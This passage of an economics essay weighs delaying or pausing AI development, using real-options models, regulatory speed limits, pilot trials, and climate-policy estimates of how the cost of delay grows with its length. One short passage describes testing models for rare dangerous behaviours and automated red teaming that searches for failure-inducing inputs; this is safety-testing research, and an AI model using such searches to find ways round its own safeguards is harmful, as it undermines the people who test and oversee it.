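| 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At a 20 percent probability of harm, a planner who learns in the lab should wait for the results before adopting any AI, while one who learns from use should adopt about two thirds of it at once. At 27 percent, a planner who could learn nothing would refuse AI, but one who learns from use should adopt almost half of it to find out whether it is harmful. If adoption is reversible, learning from use justifies full adoption up to a probability of harm of about 39 percent.

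Gans's case for faster adoption depends on harm appearing quickly and society being able to survive it. If the damage were 400 instead of 4, learning from reversible use would raise the highest acceptable probability of harm only from 0.25 percent to about 0.47 percent. If the harm were a catastrophe that killed everyone, learning would not raise it at all, because nobody would be left to use the information.

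### A speed limit for a better-informed developer

A regulator usually knows less about a technology than its developer does. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that can expand a technology over time but never shrink it. Information arrives as the technology expands and as time passes. The firm knows everything the regulator knows and possibly more. It also wants to expand more than society would like, because it captures an outsized share of the gains or escapes part of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what else the firm might learn, or how far its interests differ from society's.

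Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology itself, using only its own information, and caps the firm at that pace. The firm may go slower without penalty, and the cap changes as the regulator learns. In the technology example, suppose the smallest informative trial covers a tenth of the market. The regulator would cap the launch at a tenth this year and lift the cap next year only if the trial goes well.

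Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst-case result, whatever the firm knows or wants. Society does at least as well as it would if the regulator controlled the technology directly. A firm with no extra information might expand up to the cap, which gives the same result as direct control. If a firm that is keener than society to expand holds back, it must have seen bad news or think that bad news may come, and society benefits from its caution too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only policy that both has this worst-case guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later.

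The guarantee depends on the firm wanting to expand the technology at least as much as society does. A firm that feared lawsuits or captured little of the benefit might hold back a safe technology, and a speed limit would not make it expand faster. The regulator must also be able to measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap, and the model contains no rival firms. The theorem does not specify how high the cap should be. A pause is a speed limit that allows no expansion for a time, and it would be the right limit if the regulator's own information favoured waiting.

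In 2023 an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Koh and Sanguanmoo say the call "seems premature" in hindsight, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling them up. But three years without harm is weak evidence about rare disasters. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, it lowers the probability of a hidden flaw only from 20 percent to about 18 percent. The knowledge gained from scaling is a better argument, but it supports continuing only if people would have learned less during a pause.

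### What a pilot can reveal

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) adds a third choice for a firm deciding whether to build AI into its operations. Besides deploying now or waiting for better AI, the firm can run a pilot, which costs a little and teaches its staff to use AI well. After a pilot or a wait, the firm sees how far AI has improved and then decides whether to deploy. Its gross benefit from deploying is its skill at using AI multiplied by the quality of the AI.

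In Tewari's numerical example, deployment costs 2 and the firm's skill is 0.8, so after waiting it would deploy only if AI quality had reached 2.5. A pilot raises its skill to 1.2, which lowers the required quality to about 1.67. If quality is now 1 and the firm expects an average of 1.8 next period, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deploying now −0.098. These figures assume that a system installed today would capture a fifth of the later improvement in AI. If it captured four fifths, deploying now would be worth 0.358 and would be the best choice. In general, a pilot is better than waiting when the added skill raises the expected value of the later decision by more than the pilot costs.

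Tewari, who works at an investment firm focused on AI, lists as a limitation that the model leaves out uncertain learning. In the model, a pilot adds a known amount of skill but does not reveal whether the technology works or is dangerous. The model therefore supports using pilots to train staff, but the case for using them to test safety depends on how much a small trial can reveal.

In the technology example, a trial in a tenth of the market was worth 47 because it was certain to reveal the outcome. Suppose instead that, as in Gans's model, the chance of learning from a trial equals its size $x$, and that the company launches fully next year if it learns nothing. The trial is then worth $10 + 50x - 40x^2$. A trial in a tenth of the market is worth only 14.6, less than the 20 from launching everywhere at once. The best trial covers 62.5 percent of the market and is worth about 25.6, but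 it exposes most of the company's customers to the danger.

Rare failures of AI models present a similar problem. If a model does something dangerous once in a million queries, a test of 10,000 queries has about a 1 percent chance of catching it, while a billion queries from the public would produce about a thousand cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from small tests. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then use the highest of these probabilities to predict what would happen with many more queries. Their forecasts covered behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis, and worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. A test of 10,000 queries could therefore inform a release that handles 10 million, but a billion would be a hundred times too many.

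Another approach is to search for failures deliberately. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes automated red teaming, which uses software to search for inputs that make a model fail badly. This can show that a failure is possible without waiting for a user to encounter it. But because the search favours inputs that cause failures, its success rate does not show how often the failure would happen in ordinary use.

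Some dangers do not exist in a small trial. Gans points out that laboratory tests can identify the direct effects of AI but may miss what happens once people change their behaviour in response. For example, a social media algorithm may seem harmless in the short term but have wider effects after its release. Scaling up the results of a small test cannot reveal an effect that appears only when most people use the same system. A pilot of today's AI model also provides little evidence about abilities that only a stronger model would have.

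Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow for side effects that become visible only after a technology has operated at a large scale for long enough. A small trial that ran for years would not reveal such an effect, nor would a large one that ended after a month, and even their combined results might not.

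## The options that a delay forecloses

In the technology example, a company that waits a year can still launch on the same terms once it knows the outcome, but real opportunities often get worse while people wait. A permit can expire, a market can shrink, a rival can move in first, and equipment can become more expensive. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, points out that delay can be better than acting now only if people will know more later or the action will do more good later. People usually know more later, but the benefits of a good action shrink with time more often than they grow.

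Weeds (2002), in *Real Options and Game Theory*, describes a conference talk in which a consulting firm recommended delay. Someone from a telecommunications company asked why, since the firm had just advised the company to act decisively. The right advice depends on whether a company can wait. An oil lease lapses on a date the holder knows in advance, but a rival may act on a date that nobody knows, and its timing may depend on what the holder does. If a company would lose the whole project by failing to act today, the option to wait is worth nothing.

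### A test for foreclosed options

A delay forecloses the options that it removes or makes less valuable. These can be identified by comparing what people could do on each later date with and without the delay.

Suppose a government halts the training of new AI models from January to June, and in March an experienced team takes jobs abroad because it has nothing to train. The halt has foreclosed the option of using that team in September. Suppose also that an election in May replaces a parliament that favoured a safety law. The country can't pass the law in September either, but the election would have happened anyway. The halt has foreclosed the law only if the old parliament would have passed it without the halt.

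The test needs a list for each date because some losses are temporary. If the halt delays a model from April to October, its users lose six months of benefits but can still use it afterwards.

Other losses can outlast the pause. If a company pauses AI training but its competitors don't, it may lose the chance to launch while it still has a lead, and perhaps the chance to pause again later.

### When the opportunity may not last

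Suppose waiting a year loses the opportunity with probability $e$. The company then gains 100 only if the news is good and the opportunity still exists, so waiting is worth $50(1-e)$. Launching now is worth 20, so waiting is better only if $e$ is below 60 percent.

The relevant probability, $e$, is the chance of losing the opportunity when the news is good, because the company would not launch after bad news anyway. Suppose a rival would take a good market half the time and a bad one 10 percent of the time. The overall chance of losing the market is 30 percent, but $e$ is 50 percent, so waiting is worth 25 rather than 35.

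A similar limit applies when waiting shrinks the gain or raises the cost of launching. The company should launch now if waiting would reduce the gain from 100 to less than 40, or add more than 60 to the cost. The limit is tighter if waiting teaches the company less. If the company has only a 50% chance of learning the outcome, waiting is worth 30 instead of 50, and it should launch now if the chance of losing the opportunity altogether is above one third.

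Society may still benefit from an opportunity that passes to a rival. If the rival launches this year with the same odds, its launch is worth 20 to society, the same as if the first company had launched. Waiting is then at least as good for society as launching now, whatever the value of $e$. But a more careless rival might have only a 40 percent chance of the good outcome. Its launch would be worth $10 + 0.4 \times 100 - 0.6 \times 80 = 2$, and waiting would be better for society than launching now only if the chance of such a launch were below 62.5 percent.

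If the opportunity could disappear at any time, a hazard rate $h$ can represent the danger. In the threshold model, an option that might vanish has to grow faster while it lasts, or nobody would hold it. The equation for $b$ becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 b(b-1) + (r-\delta)b = r + h$$

If the interest and payout rates are both 4 percent and volatility is 20 percent, a 10 percent yearly hazard of losing the option raises $b$ from 2 to about 3.2. This lowers the threshold from twice the cost to about 1.5 times the cost. A 50 percent hazard lowers it to about 1.2 times the cost.

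The option of not launching can disappear too. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an essay about social movements, points out that a group with a recurring chance to take a hard-to-reverse step will almost certainly take it eventually, unless the probability of doing so keeps falling towards zero. With a constant 2 percent chance each month, the group has a 70 percent chance of taking the step within five years.

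### Opposed irreversibilities in climate policy

Sometimes both acting and waiting are hard to undo. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which seems to be a reason to emit less until scientists know how much harm they do. But cutting emissions takes new power plants and equipment, and much of their cost is sunk, meaning it can't be recovered. That is a reason to invest less now, in case the equipment turns out to be unnecessary. Kolstad (1996) studied this tension in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*.

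Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government can make factories clean up their emissions at a cost of 60. The pollutant is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and the government will learn which next year. If it is harmful, cleaning up from next year would avoid damage of 100. Cleaning up now would also avoid $x$, the lasting damage from this year's emissions.

Acting now is worth $0.5(100+x) - 60$, or $0.5x - 10$. Waiting is worth $0.5(100-60) = 20$, because the government will pay for the clean-up only if it is needed. Acting now is therefore better only if $x$ is above 60. If the government could recover half of the 60 after learning that the pollutant was harmless, acting now would be better whenever $x$ was above 30. In general, with a probability $p$ of harm and an unrecoverable cost $S$, the government should act now if

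$$p\,x > (1-p)\,S$$

The left side is the expected lasting damage from a year's delay, and the right side is the expected waste from acting before the government knows whether it needs to. If this year's pollution would soon decay, or someone could remove it later, $x$ is small and the case for waiting is stronger.

More complicated models don't give a simple answer either. Kolstad had earlier found that faster learning called for lower emissions now if the cost of control was fully recoverable, but that the effect could go either way if some of the cost was sunk. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his analysis can't be used to determine whether the prospect of learning favours lower emissions. Their model didn't include sunk investments, so this ambiguity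 arises even without a second irreversibility. One reason is that later governments can make up for past emissions by cutting future ones, so long-lived gases limit them only if they want to undo more than those cuts allow.

In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (a 1998 working paper, published in a journal in 2000), Pindyck calculates when a government should adopt a policy that costs \$2 billion and permanently ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does \$20 of damage a year, but this figure changes unpredictably, with a volatility of 20 percent. The pollutant decays at 2 percent a year, and the interest rate is 4 percent.

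Adopting the policy now would avoid expected damage worth \$2.5 billion, a net gain of \$0.5 billion. But the option to adopt it at the best time is worth \$0.78 billion, so the government should wait. The policy breaks even when damage is \$16 a ton per year, but the government should adopt it only when damage reaches \$32. If volatility were 40 percent, the threshold would be about \$60.

By the same formula, if the pollutant never decayed, the threshold would fall to about \$21, still slightly above the current damage. Waiting has an advantage in this model because adopting the policy commits society to its entire future cost, while waiting another month adds only a month of emissions. Pindyck acknowledges that treating the whole cost as sunk may be extreme. When the government can cut emissions gradually, greater uncertainty makes the first cut smaller.

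This asymmetry is a better argument against a permanent ban on AI training than against a six-month pause, which commits society only to what it loses in those six months. Pindyck also notes that Kolstad found temporary emission cuts better than permanent ones.

Greater uncertainty does not always favour waiting. In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr model unpredictable changes in the amount of a pollutant and find that a government should cut emissions immediately if this uncertainty is large enough. Pindyck also modelled an unpredictable amount of pollutant, but found that more uncertainty raised the threshold for acting. The results probably differ because the size of the random shocks in his model doesn't depend on the amount of pollutant, so cutting emissions doesn't reduce them. Saphores and Carr assume that the shocks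 grow with the amount of pollutant and that damage rises more than proportionally with that amount, so early cuts also prevent some of the worst outcomes. If more capable AI models can cause larger surprises, Saphores and Carr's result is the closer analogy for a pause.

### Would the same rule have delayed the industrial revolution?

One argument for delaying AI is that it will change the world greatly and perhaps permanently, so waiting keeps options open. Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, objected in February 2024 in a forum thread, *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, that the same argument would have favoured delaying the industrial revolution and all sorts of moral and social changes.

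The objection defeats a general rule that people should delay every large change. But another participant, emre kaplan, made a narrower argument that rests on four premises:

- The changes that AI brings will probably be irreversible.
- People can still learn about AI by studying it before they train the most powerful systems.
- Using that time to think and plan makes a permanently poor outcome less likely.
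- The improvement is worth more than the benefits lost through delay.

Barnett asked whether this meant that people should generally delay large changes. That summary leaves out the second premise, which may distinguish AI from the industrial revolution. A third participant, Michael_PJ, doubted that people at the time could have used what they learned from a delay, but thought that delaying might have been right if they could have.

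Michael_PJ also argued that the industrial revolution's success does not prove that caution would have been a mistake. In the technology example, a company that launches now and gets the good outcome ends up with 110, compared with 100 if it had waited. Waiting was still the better decision, because the company didn't know which outcome it would get.

The fourth premise is harder to defend. According to kaplan, raising the chance of "utopia" rather than "mediocrity" by 2 percent is far more important than reaching utopia ten years sooner. If this means two percentage points and mediocrity has no value, the gain is 2 percent of utopia's duration, which exceeds ten years only if utopia lasts more than 500 years. If mediocrity is half as good as utopia, utopia has to last more than 1,000 years. The argument therefore depends on giving considerable weight to the distant future.

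In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) also challenges the second and third premises. Barnett argues that planes, elevators and anaesthesia became safer mainly through widespread use, and that a halt would interrupt the same process for AI. Like Gans's, this argument for active learning holds only for failures that society can survive. Barnett thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that delay would not meaningfully reduce that risk.

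Barnett also points out that caution usually requires governments to restrict people's freedom. Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. Barnett would not accept a ten-year delay that lowered it by only one point, because nearly a billion people might die in that time who could otherwise have been saved. Those positions imply that the minimum reduction Barnett would require is between 0.1 and 10 percentage points per year of delay. In Bostrom's example with a starting risk of 50 percent, the break-even point was about 1.2 percentage points per year. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much safety a delay would bring.

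### The argument for postponing AI laws

Real-options reasoning can also support delaying regulation while AI development continues. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argues that regulators can use their authority now or hold it in reserve until they know more. The value of a new rule should therefore include its effect on their future flexibility. This argument works only if a law would be hard to undo, legislators could pass an equally good one later, and existing powers would limit the harm in the meantime.

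Rinehart warns that poorly conceived state laws could leave people worse off than before, but does not show that such laws are hard to repeal. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* defines a decision's reversibility as the inverse of the direct cost of returning to the earlier state. By this measure, a law that requires companies to report their test results is much more reversible than one that makes them build new facilities. Legislators can also make a law easier to undo by giving it an expiry date.

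Whether an equally good law will be available later depends on what the law regulates. A rule about handling customer complaints loses little if legislators pass it two years late. But if they delay a rule requiring safety tests before a developer publishes model weights, they foreclose the chance to prevent releases during those two years, because the rule can do nothing about weights that people have already downloaded.

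Rinehart counts more than 500 existing federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, along with consumer protection and product recall powers. These can be enough when a regulator can stop the harm after noticing it, as with a faulty car, but not when a model's weights have been published. Rinehart also says that detecting existential risks (dangers to humanity's survival) matters more than preventing them, but detection helps only if someone can still respond in time. Rinehart acknowledges that waiting also hurts businesses that use AI, because they don't know what rules they will face.

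For Kaplan, the irreversible step is training very powerful AI, while for Rinehart it is passing a law. Both are partly right, so the comparison from climate policy applies here too. Let $x$ be the lasting harm from a year without the law if the technology is dangerous, and $S$ the unrecoverable cost of a law that proves unnecessary. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, and $S$ is 20. Legislating now is better if $x$ is more than 180. If an expiry date reduced $S$ to 5, the threshold would fall to 45. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that legislators will learn in a year whether the technology is dangerous and can still pass the law then.

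### Why option values do not add up

A decision often involves several options, such as waiting, starting small or withdrawing later. *The Nature of Option Interactions and the Valuation of Investments* (Trigeorgis, 1993) showed that having one option can raise or lower the value of another. The size of the effect depends on the types of option, the time between them, their order, and how profitable it would be to use them.

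Suppose the technology company may be able to wait a year and learn the outcome, or to launch now and withdraw the technology before it causes the loss of 80. The table shows the value of the company's best plan in each case.

| Options available | Best plan | Value | Gain over having neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Launch now | 20 | 0 |
| Waiting only | Wait, then launch after good news | 50 | 30 |
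| Withdrawal only | Launch now, withdraw after bad news | 60 | 40 |
| Both | Launch now, withdraw after bad news | 60 | 40 |

The separate gains add up to 70, but the gain from having both options is only 40. Both options protect the company against the same loss, so one can substitute for the other.

Other options are worth more together than separately. Suppose the company has to decide now but can launch in a tenth of its market. If it could never expand, the small launch would be worth 2, so the company would choose the full launch, worth 20. An option to expand later also adds nothing if the company can only launch everywhere at once. With both options, the company can run a trial before deciding whether to expand. If the first year is certain to reveal the outcome, the trial is worth 47, which is 27 more than the full launch.

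The same problem affects estimates of what a delay forecloses. A company that can both wait and withdraw has a plan worth 60. It loses nothing if it can no longer wait, and only 10 if it can no longer withdraw, because it can wait for information instead. If it can do neither, it has to launch now without protection and loses 40. A full calculation for a pause therefore has to compare the best complete plan under the pause with the best complete plan without it.

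## Whether the cost of delay rises with its length

The total cost of a delay can be convex or concave in its length, depending on what people lose while they wait. A few examples with invented numbers can produce very different curves.

### Four cost curves

Suppose a town delays building a water plant that would save its residents 1 unit a year. Each year of delay costs them 1 unit, so the total cost rises in proportion to the length of the delay, reaching 10 units after ten years.

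Now suppose the delay postpones a single prize worth 100, such as the proceeds from selling a building, and the prize will be just as large whenever it comes. The only cost is that people discount it for longer. With a discount rate of $r$, a delay of $T$ years costs

$$100\,(1 - e^{-rT})$$

At a 3 percent discount rate, the first year of delay removes about 3.0 percent of the prize's original present value, and the tenth removes about 2.3 percent. The tenth year removes less because nine years of waiting have already reduced the present value to about 76 percent of the original, and the discount applies only to what is left. The total loss therefore rises more slowly with each year of delay and can never exceed the value of the prize.

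Delay becomes more expensive each year if people forgo a benefit that would have been growing in the meantime. If the benefit starts at 1 unit a year and grows continuously at 30 percent a year, a delay of $T$ years costs

$$\frac{e^{0.3T} - 1}{0.3}$$

The first year of delay costs about 1.2 units and the tenth about 17, so the cost curve is convex. Discounting at 3 percent lowers the tenth year's cost to about 13, but the curve stays convex. In general, if the forgone benefit grows at a rate $g$ and the discount rate is $r$, the marginal cost is proportional to $e^{(g-r)T}$, which rises with $T$ if $g$ is greater than $r$ and falls if it is smaller. The water plant's cost curve becomes slightly concave once the town discounts future savings.

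A deadline makes the cost of delay jump. If a subsidy worth 50 lapses halfway through the sixth year, a five-year delay loses none of it and a six-year delay loses all of it. The marginal cost is zero both before and after the deadline. The table compares the four cases, with discounting applied only to the prize.

| What the delay affects | Cost of year 1 | Cost of year 6 | Cost of year 10 | Total for ten years |
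|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant benefit of 1 a year | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Prize of 100, postponed | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 26 |
| Benefit growing at 30% a year | 1.2 | 5.2 | 17.4 | 64 |
| Subsidy of 50 with a deadline | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The date of a deadline is often unknown, as when a company can't tell how soon a rival will catch up, and this uncertainty spreads the jump in expected cost over many years. If the subsidy is equally likely to lapse in any of the next ten years, each year of delay has an expected cost of 5. If it has a constant hazard of 10 percent a year, the first year of delay has an expected cost of about 4.8 and the tenth only 1.9, because the subsidy has probably lapsed by then. If it will most likely lapse around the sixth year, the total expected cost rises slowly at first, then steeply, then hardly at all.

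Most real delays combine several of these costs, so the shape of the cost curve can change as the delay lengthens. Suppose a delay postpones the prize of 100 and also forgoes a benefit that starts at 0.05 a year and grows at 30 percent a year after discounting. The marginal cost starts at 3.05 a year, falls to 2.8 after about five and a half years, then rises to 6.4 by the fifteenth year. Someone extrapolating from the first five years would wrongly expect it to keep falling.

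### Benefits that are lost and benefits that arrive later

A delay can eliminate part of a benefit or only postpone it. Suppose a ferry would provide 1 unit of benefit a year for 20 years. If the ferry will wear out after 20 years of service, whenever it starts, a five-year delay postpones the service without shortening it. If a bridge will replace the ferry 20 years from now, the same delay leaves only 15 years of service. Without discounting, the delay reduces the total benefit by nothing in the first case and by 5 units in the second. At a discount rate of 3 percent, it reduces the benefit by 2.1 and 4.6 units, out of a total value of 15.

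How the cost of a delay changes with its length depends on whether a benefit that starts later also ends later. For some people it does not. A medical advance that arrives ten years late may be as useful as ever to those who are still alive, but people who died in the meantime never benefit from it.

The 30 percent example assumed that the benefit grows with the calendar, so that a late starter joins at the level everyone else has reached. But some technologies improve only once people use them. If the benefit grows at 30 percent a year from the date of launch, and a successor will replace the technology ten years from now, a one-year delay removes the last and best year of use, which is worth about 17 units. The tenth year of delay removes only the 1.2 units that a single year of use would have brought. A ten-year delay still loses 64 units in total, but the largest yearly loss now comes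 first instead of last, so the curve is concave instead of convex.

Some of the growth in AI's benefits depends on the calendar date, and some depends on how long people have had a model. Chips can keep improving during a halt, so developers can use the better ones as soon as training resumes, but customers learn to use a new model only after they have it. Rapid growth in the benefits of AI therefore does not prove that each further month of a halt costs more than the last.

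Analysts can also easily count one loss twice. At a 3 percent discount rate, a service worth 1 unit a year forever has a present value of 33.3. A year's delay loses the first year of service, which is worth about 0.99 after discounting. The same loss can be calculated as the fall in present value when the whole stream, worth 33.3, starts a year later, which is also about 0.99. Adding the two figures doubles the estimated cost of the delay.

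### The square of time in climate policy

Economists have studied the cost of delay most thoroughly in climate policy. Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019), in *Declining CO2 price paths*, found that the cost grows roughly with the square of the delay's length, so waiting twice as long costs about four times as much.

In the model, a single decision-maker represents all of society. Consumption would grow by 1.5 percent a year without climate change. At six dates between 2015 and 2300, the decision-maker chooses how much consumption to give up to cut emissions. Between those dates, the decision-maker gets good or bad news about how much damage a given amount of greenhouse gas will do. The decision-maker has Epstein-Zin preferences, which separate dislike of risk from dislike of uneven consumption over time, whereas standard climate models use one number for both.

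In the base case, warming can push the climate past a tipping point, after which society permanently loses part of its consumption. The chance of passing the tipping point over 30 years is about 11 percent at 2°C of warming and 25 percent at 3°C, rising to 100 percent at 6°C. The cost of cutting emissions falls by at least 1.5 percent a year, and faster if society has already cut a lot.

To find the cost of delay, Daniel and colleagues forbade all emission cuts during the first period and varied its length. They then calculated how much extra consumption the decision-maker would need in each year of that period to be as well off as without the ban. Slides on their paper convert the results into dollars.

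| Length of delay | Extra consumption needed each year | Total cost | Cost of the last five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 11% | \$24 trillion | \$24 trillion |
| 10 years | 23% | \$100 trillion | \$76 trillion |
| 15 years | 36% | \$230 trillion | \$130 trillion |

The cost of delay rises with the square of its length because each extra year raises the yearly compensation by about 2.3 percent of consumption and also adds a year in which society needs it. A delay of $T$ years therefore costs about $0.023\,T^2$ years' worth of consumption. A one-year delay costs about \$1 trillion.

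Later calculations by the same three economists produced a concave curve instead. Lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 years raised the total cost from about \$8 trillion to about \$19 trillion, so a delay three times as long cost a little over twice as much. This happened because society set higher carbon prices and cut emissions faster once the delay ended. Since the team had earlier found a convex curve for nearly the same question, there is good reason not to assume that cost always rises with the square of the delay, even within climate policy.

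*The welfare cost of delayed climate policy*, a newer paper by Daniel, Litterman and colleagues, including Theo Moers, also puts the cost much lower than the 2019 paper did. It estimates that a ten-year delay costs about 4 percent of consumption in each year of the delay, or compensation of about \$3.6 trillion a year. The total is \$36 trillion, compared with \$100 trillion in the 2019 paper. The percentage fell more steeply than the dollar amount, from 23 to 4, because the newer figure implies consumption of about \$90 trillion a year, more than twice the 2019 base.

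The newer paper also considers a partial delay, in which society makes about half of the optimal cuts during the decade and avoids about two thirds of the loss from doing nothing. The cost of a delay depends on how much is delayed as well as for how long, and here the first half of the cuts avoids more of the loss than the second half would.

### An objection to the 2019 model

In most climate models, the best carbon price starts low and rises. In the 2019 model, it starts high, rises briefly, then falls over the following centuries as uncertainty shrinks and cutting emissions gets cheaper. Van Wijnbergen, van der Ploeg and Olijslagers (2020) objected to this result in *Commit to a Credible Path of Rising CO2 Prices*.

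Van Wijnbergen and colleagues argue that damage from warming grows in proportion to the economy, so the price of emitting a ton of carbon dioxide should rise at least as fast as the economy grows. In their own model, shrinking uncertainty only slows the rise. The price falls only if society also removes enough carbon dioxide from the air to reverse almost all of the warming, and even then not until after 2200. They consider removal on that scale unrealistic. They also doubt that uncertainty about the damage will shrink steadily, as it does in the 2019 model.

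The objection concerns the price of carbon, not the cost of delay, which the 2019 paper calculates separately. Daniel and colleagues warn that the price can be a misleading guide to the cost of delay. In their model, a delay makes society much worse off but lowers the best carbon price afterward. The price can fall because it measures only the benefit of cutting one more ton, which a delay can reduce even while doing great harm.

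Still, both results depend on the same assumptions about uncertainty and carbon removal. Removal lets later generations repair some of the harm from a delay, so the cost of delay would probably be higher in a model with less removal. The effect of more persistent uncertainty is harder to guess. The objection is therefore a reason to distrust the exact dollar figures, but it does not show that they are too high.

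### A fixed target and a shrinking schedule

*The Cost of Delaying Action to Stem Climate Change* (2014), by the US Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that delay raises the cost of cutting emissions by 40 percent per decade. It compared costs within 106 pairs of simulations from 16 studies. Both simulations in a pair reached the same climate target, usually a limit on the concentration of greenhouse gases, but one started cutting emissions later.

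This differs from the losses Daniel and colleagues calculate. If cutting emissions would have cost 0.20 percent of output and a delay raises this to 0.28 percent, the increase is 40 percent by the council's method, although society loses only an additional 0.08 percent of its output. The method leaves out climate damage because both simulations end with roughly the same climate. Daniel and colleagues set no target, so their decision-maker can accept a warmer world after a delay, and the cost includes the resulting damage as well as the expense of cutting emissions. The council's 40 percent and the newer paper's 4 percent are therefore percentages of different quantities, and neither can be used to check the other.

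The council's figure also cannot show whether each extra year of delay costs more than the last, because the council assumed a constant cost per year. It fitted a straight line to 58 of the pairs and found that costs rose by 37 percent per decade of delay. The estimate rose to 41 percent after adjusting for differences in the targets, and to 56 percent after also adjusting for differences between the models. The main analysis left out every pair in which the delay raised costs by 400 percent or more or made the target impossible, although a steep curve would be easiest to see in those cases.

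Some individual studies found that the cost of delay rises faster as the delay gets longer. In a study by Edmonds and colleagues that the council cites, newly developed and developing countries put off their emissions cuts while the world aimed for a strict climate target. Delaying from 2012 to 2020 raised the cost by 28 percent, and delaying to 2035 raised it by more than 250 percent. The increase averaged 3.5 percentage points a year over the first eight years and about 15 points a year over the next fifteen. Luderer and colleagues found that waiting from 2010 to 2020 raised the cost of a similar target by 50 to 700 percent, depending on the model, and that waiting until 2030 put the target out of reach.

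Suppose a builder has a fixed deadline 12 months away, the job takes 12 months at normal speed, and the monthly cost rises with the square of the speed. The job costs 12 units if it starts on time, 16 if it starts three months late, 24 if six months late, and 48 if nine months late. The first three months of delay add 4 units, the next three add 8, and the three after that add 24. With a 12-month delay, the builder can't meet the deadline at any price. But if the customer will accept the building late, the builder can work at normal speed, and the only cost of the delay is the late delivery.

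Sanderson and O'Neill (2020), in *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change*, show how much the choice of target matters within a single model. They ran DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy, from 1970 and prevented any emission cuts until a chosen year. They repeated this with 1,000 combinations of assumptions about the climate, the discount rate and the cost of clean technology.

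To keep warming below 2°C, one more year of delay cost about \$0.3 trillion in 2010 and nearly \$0.6 trillion in 2020. For a limit of 1.5°C, the cost of another year rose from \$1.3 trillion to more than \$5 trillion over the same decade. The costs differ because the required pace of emissions cuts depends on the limit and the starting year. If cuts began in 2020, emissions had to fall by 30 percent per decade to stay below 2°C and by 70 percent per decade to stay below 1.5°C. If they began five years later, the required cuts were 45 and 105 percent. A cut of more than 100 percent means removing more carbon dioxide from the air than people emit.

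Sanderson and O'Neill then dropped the temperature limit and let the model balance the cost of cutting emissions against climate damage. The typical cost of cutting emissions no longer rose rapidly with delay. Most of the cost of delay came from extra climate damage, about \$0.6 trillion for another year of delay in 2020 (range \$0.1 trillion to \$1.6 trillion).

### What carries over to a pause

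All of these studies estimate the cost of delaying a protective step. While governments put off cutting emissions, they save money and the danger grows. A pause in AI training delays the step that brings the danger, so it is closer to cutting emissions, and putting off those cuts corresponds to starting the pause late.

The 2019 result therefore does not support the claim that the twelfth month of a training halt costs more than the first. At most, it is a reason not to start safety measures late, and only if the danger from AI builds up during the wait as carbon dioxide does. But some of the mechanisms behind the climate results also operate during a pause, and each can affect how the cost of the pause changes with its length.

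Goulder (2020) gives three reasons why climate policy is urgent: greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, some of the damage is irreversible, and concentrations are already close to dangerous levels. Goulder adds that rapid cuts later are likely to cost more than gradual ones now. Waiting allows time to develop cheaper methods, but Goulder expects these to offset only part of the cost.

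The build-up has a counterpart in a training halt, because each month adds to a stock of missing progress. Suppose each missing month of progress costs users 1 unit for every month that they have to do without it. The shortfall grows steadily during a halt of $T$ months, so the cost by the end is $T^2/2$. If development then resumes at its old pace, users stay $T$ months behind for as long as the shortfall matters. If that is $L$ months, the total is

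$$\frac{T^2}{2} + TL$$

If an overhang of chips and methods lets developers catch up at once, $L$ is zero. A six-month halt then costs 18 units and a twelve-month halt costs 72, four times as much. If users stay behind for five years, the two halts cost 378 and 792 units, slightly more than double. Catching up quickly therefore makes the halt cost much less, but makes the cost rise faster in proportion to the halt's length. It also brings the most capable models sooner, which may defeat part of the halt's purpose.

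In climate policy, the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide lasts for centuries, so most of it falls after the delay has ended. That alone would make the cost nearly proportional to the length of the delay. But damage also rises faster than temperature, so each added year of delay costs more than the one before. The Council of Economic Advisers estimates that warming of 3°C instead of 2°C costs 0.9 percent of world output every year, and that the next degree costs another 1.2 percent. The cost of halting AI training would also rise faster than the length of the halt if the twelfth month of lost progress mattered more than the first. That might happen if the missing models would have helped to build better ones, but it is less likely if users had already met their most urgent needs with existing models.

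The state hazard from existing AI models may also rise during a halt, as people find new ways to misuse them. If it starts at 0.002 a month and rises by 0.0002 every month, the first six months add 0.015 to the cumulative hazard and the next six add about 0.022. Protective measures for existing models could reverse this trend, making the later months safer than the earlier ones.

Irreversibility makes a loss permanent, but it does not make later months of a halt more damaging than earlier ones. If a team moves abroad in the third month, the fourth month adds nothing to that loss. Thresholds apply more directly, because the month in which a rival catches up or an international agreement expires can be more damaging than all the earlier months combined. In those cases the timing of the halt matters more than its length, and two six-month halts can cause very different losses if only one of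 them includes the critical date.

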